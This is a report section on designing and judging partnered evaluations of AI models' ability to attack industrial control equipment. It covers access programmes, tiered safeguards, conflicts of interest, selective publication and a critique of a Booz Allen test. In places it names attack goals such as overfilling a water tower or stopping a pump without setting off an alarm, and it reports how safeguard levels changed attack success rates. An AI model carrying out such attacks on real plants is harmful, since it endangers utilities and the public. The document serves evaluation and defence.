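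Utilities can also sponsor tests of products they might buy. Berkshire Hathaway Energy, Duke Energy and Xcel Energy joined the Department of Energy in sponsoring the Clean Energy Cybersecurity Accelerator. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory, now the National Laboratory of the Rockies, ran the program. The sponsors helped choose a security problem for each round, companies applied with products they said would solve it, and the laboratory attacked the products on a simulated grid and published reports. The first round dealt with controlling who can log in to grid equipment. A company that sells a defensive product has good reason to take part because it wants utilities to see the product work, while a controller maker has less to gain from a demonstration that an AI model can stop its controller.

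### Prizes for breaking a product

Pwn2Own Miami was a contest, open to anyone, that paid for successful attacks on industrial software. The Zero Day Initiative, the security company Trend Micro's programme for buying software flaws, held it in 2020, 2022 and 2023. Contestants prepared their attacks in advance and demonstrated them on stage against named products, some of which the organisers had set up with a vendor's help. The organisers bought each successful attack with the prize money and gave the details to the vendor, which had 120 days to release a fix before the organisers published them. In 2022 they paid $400,000 for 26 previously unknown flaws.

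The contest result became public the same day, with the product's name, and vendors had no agreement that let them block it. This is close to what an AI evaluator wants from a publication clause. But the contest mainly targeted programs that run on ordinary computers, such as operator screens and engineering software, so it was a poor guide to controllers and an even poorer one to physical damage.

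The scoring would also need to change for an AI model. Contestants typically had up to three attempts, and one success was enough. An attack that works half the time has an 87.5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. Contest results also leave out the months of preparation and the products that contestants tried to break at home and gave up on.

### The access programmes of 2026

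Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest of these programmes to involve industrial companies. It began in April 2026 with roughly 50 partners, and in June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026). Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

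In *Dragos Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing to Strengthen Security Across Critical Infrastructure*, Lavender describes how Dragos used Mythos Preview to look for unknown flaws in its own products. Dragos sends its findings to Anthropic for combined reporting and intends to share what it learns about AI models and OT software. Rockwell Automation joined Project Glasswing in September with access to Mythos 5, which its security teams use to find, confirm, rank and fix flaws. Both companies therefore chose their own targets and kept the raw results in-house, apart from what they passed to Anthropic.

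Rockwell's standard software licence forbids benchmarking and bypassing security protections. But Rockwell has sent equipment to CyTRICS and now pays staff to attack its own software with a restricted AI model, so it doesn't seem to object to testing in principle. An evaluator who asks for a written exception to the licence and offers to tell Rockwell about flaws early might have a better chance of getting permission than the licence suggests.

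Utilities waited longer than vendors. Duke Energy and other US electricity companies spent months asking Anthropic and the government for access to the models and got it only in late summer, according to Infobae, which cites Bloomberg. They are testing the models and building them into their defences. Centrii, a security firm for renewable energy plants, announced on 5 November that Anthropic had approved it for access too.

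OpenAI has a comparable programme, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI committed $1 billion to it in September. The money subsidises access to models, training and technical support, and a US branch covers water systems and electricity providers. OpenAI is also working with more than 35 technology and security companies to put its models into their products. Google is one of Glasswing's partners.

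On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger scheme with three levels of access, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming flaws. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks, but Anthropic still blocks actions that could cause physical harm. Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and covers high-risk systems such as power grids, and Anthropic and the US government review each applicant together. Individual researchers can't get Red Team or Specialized Access. An evaluator testing whether a model could black out a substation would probably need Specialized Access.

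Two days later, Anthropic (2026) announced the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which offers models, on-site engineers and threat research to companies that protect OT. None of the eleven founding partners is a utility. Two make equipment (Hitachi and Rockwell), four are consultancies (Accenture, Booz Allen, Deloitte and PwC), and five are security companies (CrowdStrike, Dragos, Insane Cyber, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks). Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that the partners will look for weaknesses in their customers' systems and repair them. Sabin adds that Anthropic did not specify who pays for the computing, and that it is unclear how the partners will test fixes without disrupting a plant.

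Hitachi (2026) gives the clearest account of what a vendor contributes to a partnership and gains from it. The company will join working groups and share its OT expertise, and it will use what it learns to improve its own control systems and a security service it launched in September. Hitachi (2026) does not mention lending equipment.

| Partnership | Who supplies the equipment | Who pays | Who sees the raw results | What the public gets |
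|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyTRICS | Vendors and asset owners | The US government; vendors contribute equipment | The laboratories and the vendor | Advisories on individual flaws |
| LOGIIC | Vendors and members | Members and the US government | The testers and the consortium | Summary reports |
| Clean Energy Cybersecurity Accelerator | The product's maker and the laboratory | The US government and utilities | The laboratory, and probably the maker and sponsors | Reports on products |
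| Pwn2Own Miami | The organisers, sometimes with a vendor's help | The organisers and sponsors | The contestant, the organisers and the vendor | Results the same day, details later |
| Project Glasswing | Each partner uses its own systems | Anthropic provides credits; partners provide staff | The partner, with some findings sent to Anthropic | Combined totals and some advisories |
| Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | The partners' customers | Not settled in public | Probably the partner and its customer | Nothing substantial yet |

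### Why a count of flaws does not measure a model

Glasswing's partners reported at least 129,000 confirmed flaws between April and July 2026. The total came from 33 reports covering only some of the partners, who sorted their findings in different ways, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). The total shows that the models find many flaws, but not how many attempts they made, how many hours people spent helping, or what share of the flaws were in industrial products. A partner could report ten times as many flaws with the same model by searching ten times as much code.

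The total is also a weak measure of safety, because it counts flaws that have been confirmed but not necessarily repaired. Anthropic says that Glasswing has not reduced cyber risk enough. According to POWER, repairs are especially slow in power plants and substations, where they often need a planned outage, the vendor's cooperation and a regulator's approval.

Fixing flaws also conflicts with measuring a model's performance. If Rockwell patches a flaw partway through testing, the model then faces a different controller, and the results from before and after the patch no longer belong to the same series. Defenders would be foolish to delay the patch, so the evaluator has to keep one set of controllers on the old firmware until the last run while the vendor repairs everything else.

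When Anthropic introduced the three access levels, it published a test of how each level's safeguards affected Claude Opus 5.5's performance. The model made five attempts at each of ten multistage attack challenges at each level. Without approved access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded, so the success rate of 8 per cent mostly measures the safeguards. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68 per cent. Readers could not interpret a report on a waterworks test that left out the access level.

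That experiment had fixed tasks, repeated runs and published conditions, but the developer scored its own model, and the tasks did not involve a real plant. The Critical Infrastructure Defense Program could supply much of what was missing. Rockwell makes controllers, Booz Allen has a laboratory full of them, and Dragos knows how plants use them. The partners would have to agree on the tasks before the first run, for instance overfilling a tower or stopping a pump without setting off an alarm. They would also need an asset owner to supply or check the plant configuration, and an outside scorer, such as a national laboratory or a body like SRI.

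The number of test runs needed depends on the claim the evaluator wants to support. If a model fails all 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 failures in a row, assuming independent runs. At half a day per run, that would occupy one test bench for 150 working days, and a newer model would probably be out by then. Ten identical benches could finish in three weeks. A vendor could make that possible by lending ten controllers, which would help the evaluator more than a single expensive one.

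The Department of Energy already has a testbed for AI models, Mjölnir, where utilities and vendors can upload a model and attack it to find out whether someone could manipulate it or extract its data (FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*). Evaluators can't use the results to determine what a model could do to a plant, because the tests measure how well the model withstands attack.

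### From first approach to closing report

The Siemens work at Idaho gives a rough idea of the time needed. Its schedule allowed about six months from shipping the system to the report, not counting the time the two sides took to agree on the project. An evaluator starting from nothing should probably allow nine months to a year.

1. Write one page that states the claim, the equipment or records needed to test it, and what the partner will get. A general request for "cooperation" tends to end up with a sales or press office that can't approve anything.
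2. Approach the vendor's product security team. At a utility, approach the head of security and the plant manager together, because either can stop the project. Ask early who will sign. Many projects lose months to an enthusiastic contact who has no authority.
3. Apply for the AI model at the same time. Review for Red Team Access can take a few weeks, and Duke and the other utilities needed months. Ask whether the partner has government contracts that limit its choice of model. After the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain threat in March 2026, Dragos, a government contractor, said it would keep using the company's models unless it received a formal order to stop, according to Bloomberg's *Dragos CEO Says He Won’t Drop Anthropic Without a Formal Order* (2026). Another partner might have stopped at once.
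4. Hold a technical meeting before the lawyers start drafting, and invite the integrator. Engineers can often settle in an hour that the test needs one pump controller and a simulated tower. Without them, the draft contract may cover a whole plant, which no owner will sign.
5. Sign an agreement that lists the equipment, its value, the return date, the people who may read the transcripts and the party that pays for using the model. It also has to contain the publication and liability terms. Read the AI developer's own terms as well. For its free scanner of open-source code, Anthropic caps its liability at $1,000, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, and a similar cap would barely cover one ruined controller.
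6. Record the state of each device on arrival, including its firmware version, and run the scripted attack that proves the bench works. Evaluators who skip this can't tell later whether the AI model or the courier broke the controller.
7. Fix the tasks, the number of runs and the scoring in writing, and give the outside scorer a copy. Do a few trial runs first and leave them out of the results. During the real series, the partner's engineers may repair the bench but shouldn't advise the model, and the evaluator should log every time somebody steps in.
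8. Report flaws to one named person at the vendor while the series continues. If the vendor stops replying, ask CISA to coordinate. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* takes the vendor's responsiveness into account when it sets a publication date.
9. Send the partner the draft, publish the report, return the equipment and delete the records. Reports often stall here because the partner's contact has changed jobs and the successor wants to reopen the terms. A signed outline of the report from step 7 makes that harder.

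The small waterworks needs a shorter version of this. Its one engineer might give the evaluator two days, one to explain the pump program and another to check the simulation. The evaluator should pay for those days or for someone to cover the engineer's normal work.

### Partnership or independent purchase

Buying a controller from a distributor is faster than negotiating access with the vendor, and the vendor has no right to recall the unit or review a draft. Zhou and colleagues tested four makes this way and published the names. Speed matters more for AI models than for most products, because few people still use a model after the year it can take to negotiate a result.

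Partners can offer knowledge that is hard to buy. A vendor's engineers know why a controller rejects a command in one mode, and a plant's engineers know about the cut-out that isn't on any drawing. Partners can also fix the flaws that testing finds. An outsider can only report them, because the vendor has to write the patch and the asset owner has to install it.

The choice between the two usually depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make. An evaluator can buy what it needs to warn about a common controller, but it needs a town's help to give reassurance about that town's tower. The choice is harder for cases in between, such as comparing three strong models on a realistic water plant. The realism is worth having, but a slow partner could delay the comparison until it is out of date.

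In such cases it is often best for the evaluator to buy the controllers and ask partners only for knowledge. The evaluator runs a first series of tests on its own configuration and shows the results to the vendor and a utility. They can point out what is unrealistic, and the evaluator runs a second series with the corrections. If the talks fail, it can still publish the first series. A vendor is also more likely to cooperate once it has seen an AI model stop its controller in, for example, 7 of 20 attempts.

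The evaluator should decide before the first meeting which results it would publish without the partner, so it can keep the files for those results separate from the partner's.

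## Conflicts of interest and how to judge a partnered test

Keeping separate files protects an evaluator's right to publish, but readers still can't tell whether a partner influenced the result. Almost everyone who can supply a controller, a plant configuration or an AI model would gain more from one outcome than from another. They can get that outcome without cheating, because someone has to choose the firmware, the passwords and the number of attempts, and a partner can change the success rate substantially through choices that each look reasonable.

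### What each party hopes to see

An equipment vendor usually wants AI models to fail against its controllers. But it may welcome a successful attack on an old product that has a more secure successor, since the attack gives customers a reason to upgrade.

Security firms tend to gain from alarming results because worried owners buy protection. They also want to show that their own products stop the attack. In September 2026, for example, Booz Allen reported that a leading AI model could take over a network without human direction, and it introduced Guile, a product that lures AI attackers towards decoys, according to the trade outlet ExecutiveBiz. Booz Allen says its own testing showed that its defensive methods cut the attackers' success by more than 95 per cent. In its announcement, it presents the threat measurements, the defensive methods and Guile as parts of a single approach.

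An AI developer may want either result from a test of its model. If the model fails to compromise the control system, the developer can argue for selling it widely. If it succeeds, the developer can argue that the model is powerful, that access to it should be restricted, and that defenders need it. A developer with two models might prefer a weak result for the one on general sale and a strong result for the restricted one.

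Asset owners mostly prefer that nobody finds anything, because a finding costs money to fix and may attract a regulator's attention. Some indirect evidence suggests that owners test too little. In a survey by the SANS Institute, only 14 per cent of industrial security leaders reported routine technical testing, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026). Yet every leader who answered expected their plant to keep running if attackers took over all its office systems. Among 696 practitioners, only 15 per cent said their critical processes could run safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours. This is consistent with owners avoiding bad news, but SANS didn't measure motives, and it surveyed fewer leaders than practitioners. Staff at the same owner can also disagree, because a security manager with too little budget may welcome an alarming result.

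Evaluators want to keep their access. AISI can't test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it, a university hopes to borrow another controller, and a commercial tester hopes for another contract. Evaluators also gain from publicity, and striking results attract it more easily than dull ones.

For a test at the small-town waterworks, the interests might divide as follows.

| Result | Who gains | Who loses |
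|---|---|---|
| The model often overfills the tower | Security firms, rival vendors, a developer selling restricted access | The controller's vendor, the waterworks, a developer planning a wide release |
| The model almost always fails | The vendor, the waterworks, a developer planning a wide release | Security firms |
| The model fails only when a security product is running | The product's maker | The controller's vendor, if its own protections did nothing |

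A vendor and a security firm can check each other's work. The vendor would notice if the firm had set a password that no customer uses, and the firm would notice if the vendor had switched off remote access. This works only if both can see the set-up and neither can stop publication, because if each had a veto, they would probably publish only the results that neither objected to.

Partners' interests often align. Insane Cyber's *From 120 Hours to 10 Minutes* describes a conversation between the security firm's chief executive and Anthropic's head of national security about an AI model that produced a solid first pass at an industrial investigation in about ten minutes. The chief executive estimated that one of his best analysts would have needed about 120 hours for the work. The estimate may be fair, but both companies benefit from a large gap between the two times, and a first pass is not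 a finished investigation.

Security companies also ran or hosted four of the six AI tests described earlier: the Dragos contest and the tests by Frenos, Forescout and Booz Allen. As far as the public accounts show, no equipment vendor helped design any of them. A vendor would have had reason to argue that the target was too easy.

### How bias enters

The choice of device and settings probably matters most. Whoever sets up the waterworks bench decides whether the pump controller has its default password and runs current firmware, and whether the high-level cut-out works. Any of these could turn a success into a failure. The evaluator can also choose which number to put first. Yeni Şafak's headline on the Frenos study gave a 90 per cent success rate, which applied only to the three best models.

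Advance notice lets a vendor patch the controller before the test. The vendor's customers benefit if they also get the patch, but the result then applies to a version that few plants run. An AI developer with advance notice of the tasks could likewise adjust the model's safeguards or train it on similar problems. The evaluator can reduce both risks by buying a unit from a distributor before announcing the test and by keeping some tasks secret until the first run.

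Vendor staff in the room can unintentionally help or hinder a test. If an engineer says "that's odd" when a pump starts, the person operating the AI model learns that something worked. Evaluators may also be reluctant to run an embarrassing attack twenty times in front of the people who lent the equipment. To avoid this, the engineers can do most of their work before the test series begins and stay out of the room while it runs.

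Payment creates a conflict of interest even when the contract doesn't tie it to the result. A tester with one large client knows it could lose next year's work if its report is unwelcome. Free model access, loaned controllers and invitations to closed programmes can have the same effect, although they don't appear in the accounts as income.

An evaluator can also mislead readers by running several series of attempts and reporting only the best one. Suppose a model succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and the evaluator runs five independent series of ten attempts, each with slightly different instructions. Each series has about a 15 per cent chance of five or more successes, so the chance that at least one series reaches five is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56 per cent. An evaluator who published only that series would report a success rate of at least 50 per cent, and might sincerely believe that its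 instructions were the right ones.

Selective publication can do more damage. Suppose an evaluator tests one AI model against eight controllers from eight vendors, and the model's attacks succeed in 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 per cent of attempts. If the vendors of the three controllers above 50 per cent withhold their results, the published average falls from 45 to 30 per cent. A security firm that published only those three results would report an average of 70 per cent.

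Readers can partly correct for this if they know how many results are missing. The five published rates add up to 150, and each of the three missing rates is between 0 and 100. The average of all eight is therefore between 150 ÷ 8 and 450 ÷ 8, or roughly 19 to 56 per cent. A reader who doesn't know how many results were withheld has no reason to doubt the published average of 30 per cent.

Selective participation is harder to correct because vendors that expect to do badly never enter the test. An evaluator can publish a list of the vendors it approached, but a vendor that declined because it was busy would then look as if it had expected to do badly.

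### Evidence from medicine

Nobody has measured how sponsorship affects AI tests on industrial equipment, but researchers have studied its effect in medicine for decades. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a Cochrane systematic review of 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

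The sponsored studies were about as good as the others on most of the usual measures of quality and somewhat better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks could not explain the difference. The comparison is observational, so part of the difference could be genuine, for example if companies mainly pay for trials of their most promising products.

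Other studies help explain how the gap arises. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, examined trials that compared antipsychotic drugs directly and found that 90 per cent of the company-sponsored ones favoured the sponsor's drug. The likely causes included the choice of dose and patients. On a test bench, the choice of password or firmware version could bias the result in a similar way. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials*, compared published papers with the US drug regulator's files on 74 trials. In the published papers, 94 per cent of the trials appeared positive, but the regulator had judged only 51 per cent positive.

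The sizes of these effects don't transfer to AI tests. A drug maker wants its drug to work, so readers know which way the bias probably runs. In a test of an AI attacker, one partner may want a high success rate while another wants a low one. Medicine also has thousands of trials to compare and a regulator that sees the unpublished results, while AI tests on controllers have neither.

The finding about quality checks probably does apply to partnered tests. A test with careful logs and a sound test bench can still mislead, because the partner may have influenced which question the evaluator asked or which results the evaluator published. A reader who finds no flaw in the method should still ask what else the evaluator tested.

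### MITRE's industrial evaluations

In 2021 MITRE Engenuity, an offshoot of the US research organisation MITRE, openly gave vendors a large role in a test of how well five industrial security products detected an attack modelled on Triton. Triton is malware that targets safety systems and had shut down a Saudi refinery. The products came from Armis, Claroty, Dragos, Microsoft and Taiwan's Institute for Information Industry. According to Security Magazine's *MITRE Engenuity releases first ATT&CK evaluations for industrial control systems security tools* (2021), the vendors paid for the evaluations. MITRE's experts carried out the attacks, and each vendor's staff operated its product as the defending team.

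The design dealt openly with several conflicts of interest. MITRE emulated the same malware for all five products and published results for each, so no vendor could quietly withdraw a bad result. Readers knew who had paid. Because the vendors were rivals, each had a reason to object if MITRE favoured another.

The results still described the products at their best. A vendor's own experts probably notice more on its screens than a waterworks' only engineer would. Triton was also well documented by then, so vendors could prepare for it, though MITRE had a good reason to choose it, since the public record made a faithful copy possible. Participation was voluntary, so the results don't show how the absent vendors would have done. In 2025, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne stayed out of MITRE's round for ordinary office security products.

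An AI evaluator could adapt the design by having the same model attack controllers from several vendors, each of which pays the same fee. The vendors' engineers could defend their controllers in one series of tests and be absent from a second. Comparing the results would show how much they depend on expert defenders, which an asset owner needs to know before applying them to its own plant.

### Paid evaluators and independent auditors

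AI developers usually choose the outsiders who test their models, and some pay them. Evaluators and developers often call such work independent, which can mean several things. For example, the AI developer Reflection includes an "Irregular Independent Cyber External Evaluation" among the third-party tests in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Irregular is a separate company, but to judge whether the test was independent in a stronger sense, a reader would need to know who paid for it, who chose the tasks, and whether the developer could have kept the result private.

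Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index (2026) ranks AI models by how well they attack ordinary office networks and find flaws in software. The company says its results are "independently verified" using network traffic, security logs and transcripts. These records are a useful check because they don't rely on what the AI model claims to have done, but they are not independent of Booz Allen, which runs the network that produces them.

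A paid evaluator may also be less able to speak freely. A confidentiality clause could explain why Irregular wouldn't say whether the break-outs from its tests had affected other clients. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has said that it doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. It still needs developers to give it access to their models.

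Proposals for stronger independence appeared in 2025 and 2026:

- The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) commits developers who sign it to using independent external evaluators for their riskiest models. It makes exceptions, including when a developer searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The developer makes the appointment.
- California's Senate Bill 813, as its sponsor introduced it in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. The attorney general would have considered each body's independence from the industry, but developers could still have chosen among the approved bodies.
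- Brundage and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), proposed four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. They want auditors to have deep, secure access to information that isn't public.
- US agencies led by CISA and the NSA recommended independent testing in voluntary guidance on containing AI models during tests, as reported by Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.

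The EU code and the California bill let developers choose their own evaluators, which may encourage evaluators to compete by being lenient. Factory inspections provide good evidence on this. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was exceeding pollution limits, and the factories cut their pollution.

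The experiment combined several reforms, so it doesn't show how much central payment achieved by itself. Smoke from a chimney is also far easier to measure than an AI model's attack skill. Still, the experiment is more direct evidence than anything available for AI. A central fund could work in much the same way, with developers and vendors paying into it and a public body choosing the evaluator.

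Financial auditing has a simpler rule. Since 2002, US law has barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. A similar rule for AI tests would stop a firm from evaluating a developer's model while being that developer's commercial partner. It would also exclude many of the people who know industrial equipment best, since most of them work for companies that sell products or services.

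### What the safeguards miss

Every partnered test should disclose conflicts of interest. Disclosure takes little effort, but readers who learn of a conflict don't know how much to discount the result. Disclosure can even make things worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who could see it better. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. They exaggerated more when they knew the estimators would learn of this conflict, and the estimators didn't correct for it enough.

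Stating the tasks in advance prevents an evaluator from redefining success after seeing the results. The evaluator can still choose tasks that it expects the model to pass or fail. At the waterworks, "start the pump" and "keep the tower overflowing for ten minutes" are both clear tasks, but a security firm and a vendor would prefer different ones. An outside engineer should therefore review the tasks before anyone registers them, and the evaluator should include some from each side.

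Outside scoring prevents a company from scoring its own work. When Alias Robotics entered its agent in the Dragos contest, Dragos kept the score. Alias Robotics still chose what to emphasise, and its *Dragos OT CTF 2025* presents sixth place as a top-ten achievement. An outside scorer also can't see attempts that nobody submits, so it should receive the complete logs directly from the test bench.

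Separate funding removes the most obvious pressure. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announced Stormbreaker, a testbed for AI models in power systems and OT that the department developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. A test there wouldn't need to rely on a security firm's marketing budget. But a government may also want to promote its own country's AI industry or avoid alarming the public about its water supply, and a publicly funded laboratory still needs somebody to give it the AI model to test.

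An unpartnered comparison bench is the best check on a partner's choice of equipment and settings. The evaluator buys the same controller from a distributor, sets it up without the vendor's help, and repeats the tasks. Suppose the model succeeds in 4 of 20 attempts on the vendor's bench and 12 of 20 on the purchased one. If both benches were equally difficult, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, so the evaluator should look for a difference in firmware or settings. A gap of 7 against 10 would be very weak evidence that the benches differ. The comparison can't reveal mistakes that both benches share, such as an unrealistic pump program. It also can't be used to check a town's plant configuration, because the evaluator can't buy a second copy.

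Good reporting can make up for some of these gaps, as AISI showed in December 2026 with a test on an office network called Zero Energy. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security architecture. AISI named the three OpenAI models it tested and reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI also disclosed facts that weaken the result, so readers can weigh it: nobody was defending the network, AISI had switched off one of the Windows protections, and a mistake in the router settings had given the models an easier way in. But the test involved no industrial equipment, and AISI still depended on OpenAI for access to any model that wasn't yet public.

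### The checklist applied to Booz Allen

Booz Allen had several commercial interests in the subject of its October 2026 test. It sells access to the laboratory where the test took place. A month before the test, it had called for enforceable deadlines for infrastructure operators to show that they are ready for AI attacks. Such deadlines would create work for consultants.

Booz Allen also has ties to two AI developers. According to ExecutiveBiz, Booz Allen and OpenAI announced a partnership earlier in 2026 that gives Booz Allen's engineers specialised training and insight into OpenAI's product plans, and they described a "feedback loop" between the two companies. Booz Allen is also a founding partner in Anthropic's infrastructure programme, which Anthropic announced two days after Booz Allen published the test.

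| Question | Booz Allen's test | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the equipment and settings? | Booz Allen, in its own laboratory | The devices were real, but how typical they were is uncertain |
| Who set the tasks, and when? | Booz Allen set all eight; press accounts give no date | Eight out of eight may partly reflect the choice of tasks |
| Which models, versions and access levels? | Two leading models, unnamed | Nobody outside can repeat the test exactly |
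| How many attempts, including failures? | Press accounts describe some setbacks but give no totals | There is no success rate |
| Who scored the results? | Apparently Booz Allen | An outsider would need the logs to check |
| Who stood to gain? | Booz Allen sells industrial security services and a product against AI attackers | It had a reason to prefer an alarming result |
| What ties did it have to AI developers? | A partnership with OpenAI and a founding role in Anthropic's programme | Without the models' names, readers can't tell whether it tested a partner's model |
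| Could anyone block publication? | No outside veto is public; Booz Allen controlled its own report | Unpublished tests are possible |
| Has anyone repeated it? | No public repetition | The result rests on one company's work |

The missing model names are the hardest omission to excuse, because Booz Allen names the models in its Cyber Weapon Index. The index also shows that a developer can affect its model's score by granting or withholding access. Booz Allen notes that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to attack where Booz Allen had no privileged account or the developer did not offer one. The testing software matters too. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that Booz Allen paired a low-ranked model with an additional program, and that this was enough to undo the ranking. The industrial test may have been just as sensitive to access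 and software.

### In defence of the test

The best argument for Booz Allen is that its main claim needs little trust. It claimed that AI models could take control of real industrial equipment in a laboratory, and whether a robotic arm moved leaves little room for interpretation. A conflict of interest matters much more for a success rate, because the company could choose what to count. The methods were also unsurprising, since the models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own commands. Zhou and colleagues also found that AI models could do harm through real controllers, and nothing in their paper shows that they had a security product to sell.

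Booz Allen was also unusually well qualified. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* lists more than 500 industrial security assessments and over 200 credentialed specialists. If a rule on conflicts had excluded the company, there might have been no test on a comparable range of equipment in 2026. The devices came from several makers, so no single equipment vendor appears to have controlled the result.

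Booz Allen also reported facts that weakened its message, including the human approvals and the attempts that its defences stopped. Much of its advice, listed in InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), consists of standard measures that an owner can take without hiring the company, such as removing default passwords and practising recovery from backups. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* describes an earlier Booz Allen study that raised security concerns about Chinese coding models but also reported that one of them, Kimi K2.5, had produced fewer vulnerabilities than the American model it tested.

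Even leaving the models unnamed may be justified, because naming them would show attackers which ones to use and would advertise their developers. If Booz Allen did test its partners' models, leaving out the names kept those partners from boasting about the result.

This defence is convincing for the claim that leading models can operate weakly protected industrial equipment, but not for any claim about how often or how fast they succeed. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article, makes the same distinction and calls for independent replication. Booz Allen could enable this without publishing anything sensitive by confidentially giving another laboratory the models' names, the device settings and the full logs. That laboratory could then run each of the same eight tasks twenty times and publish the failures along with the successes.
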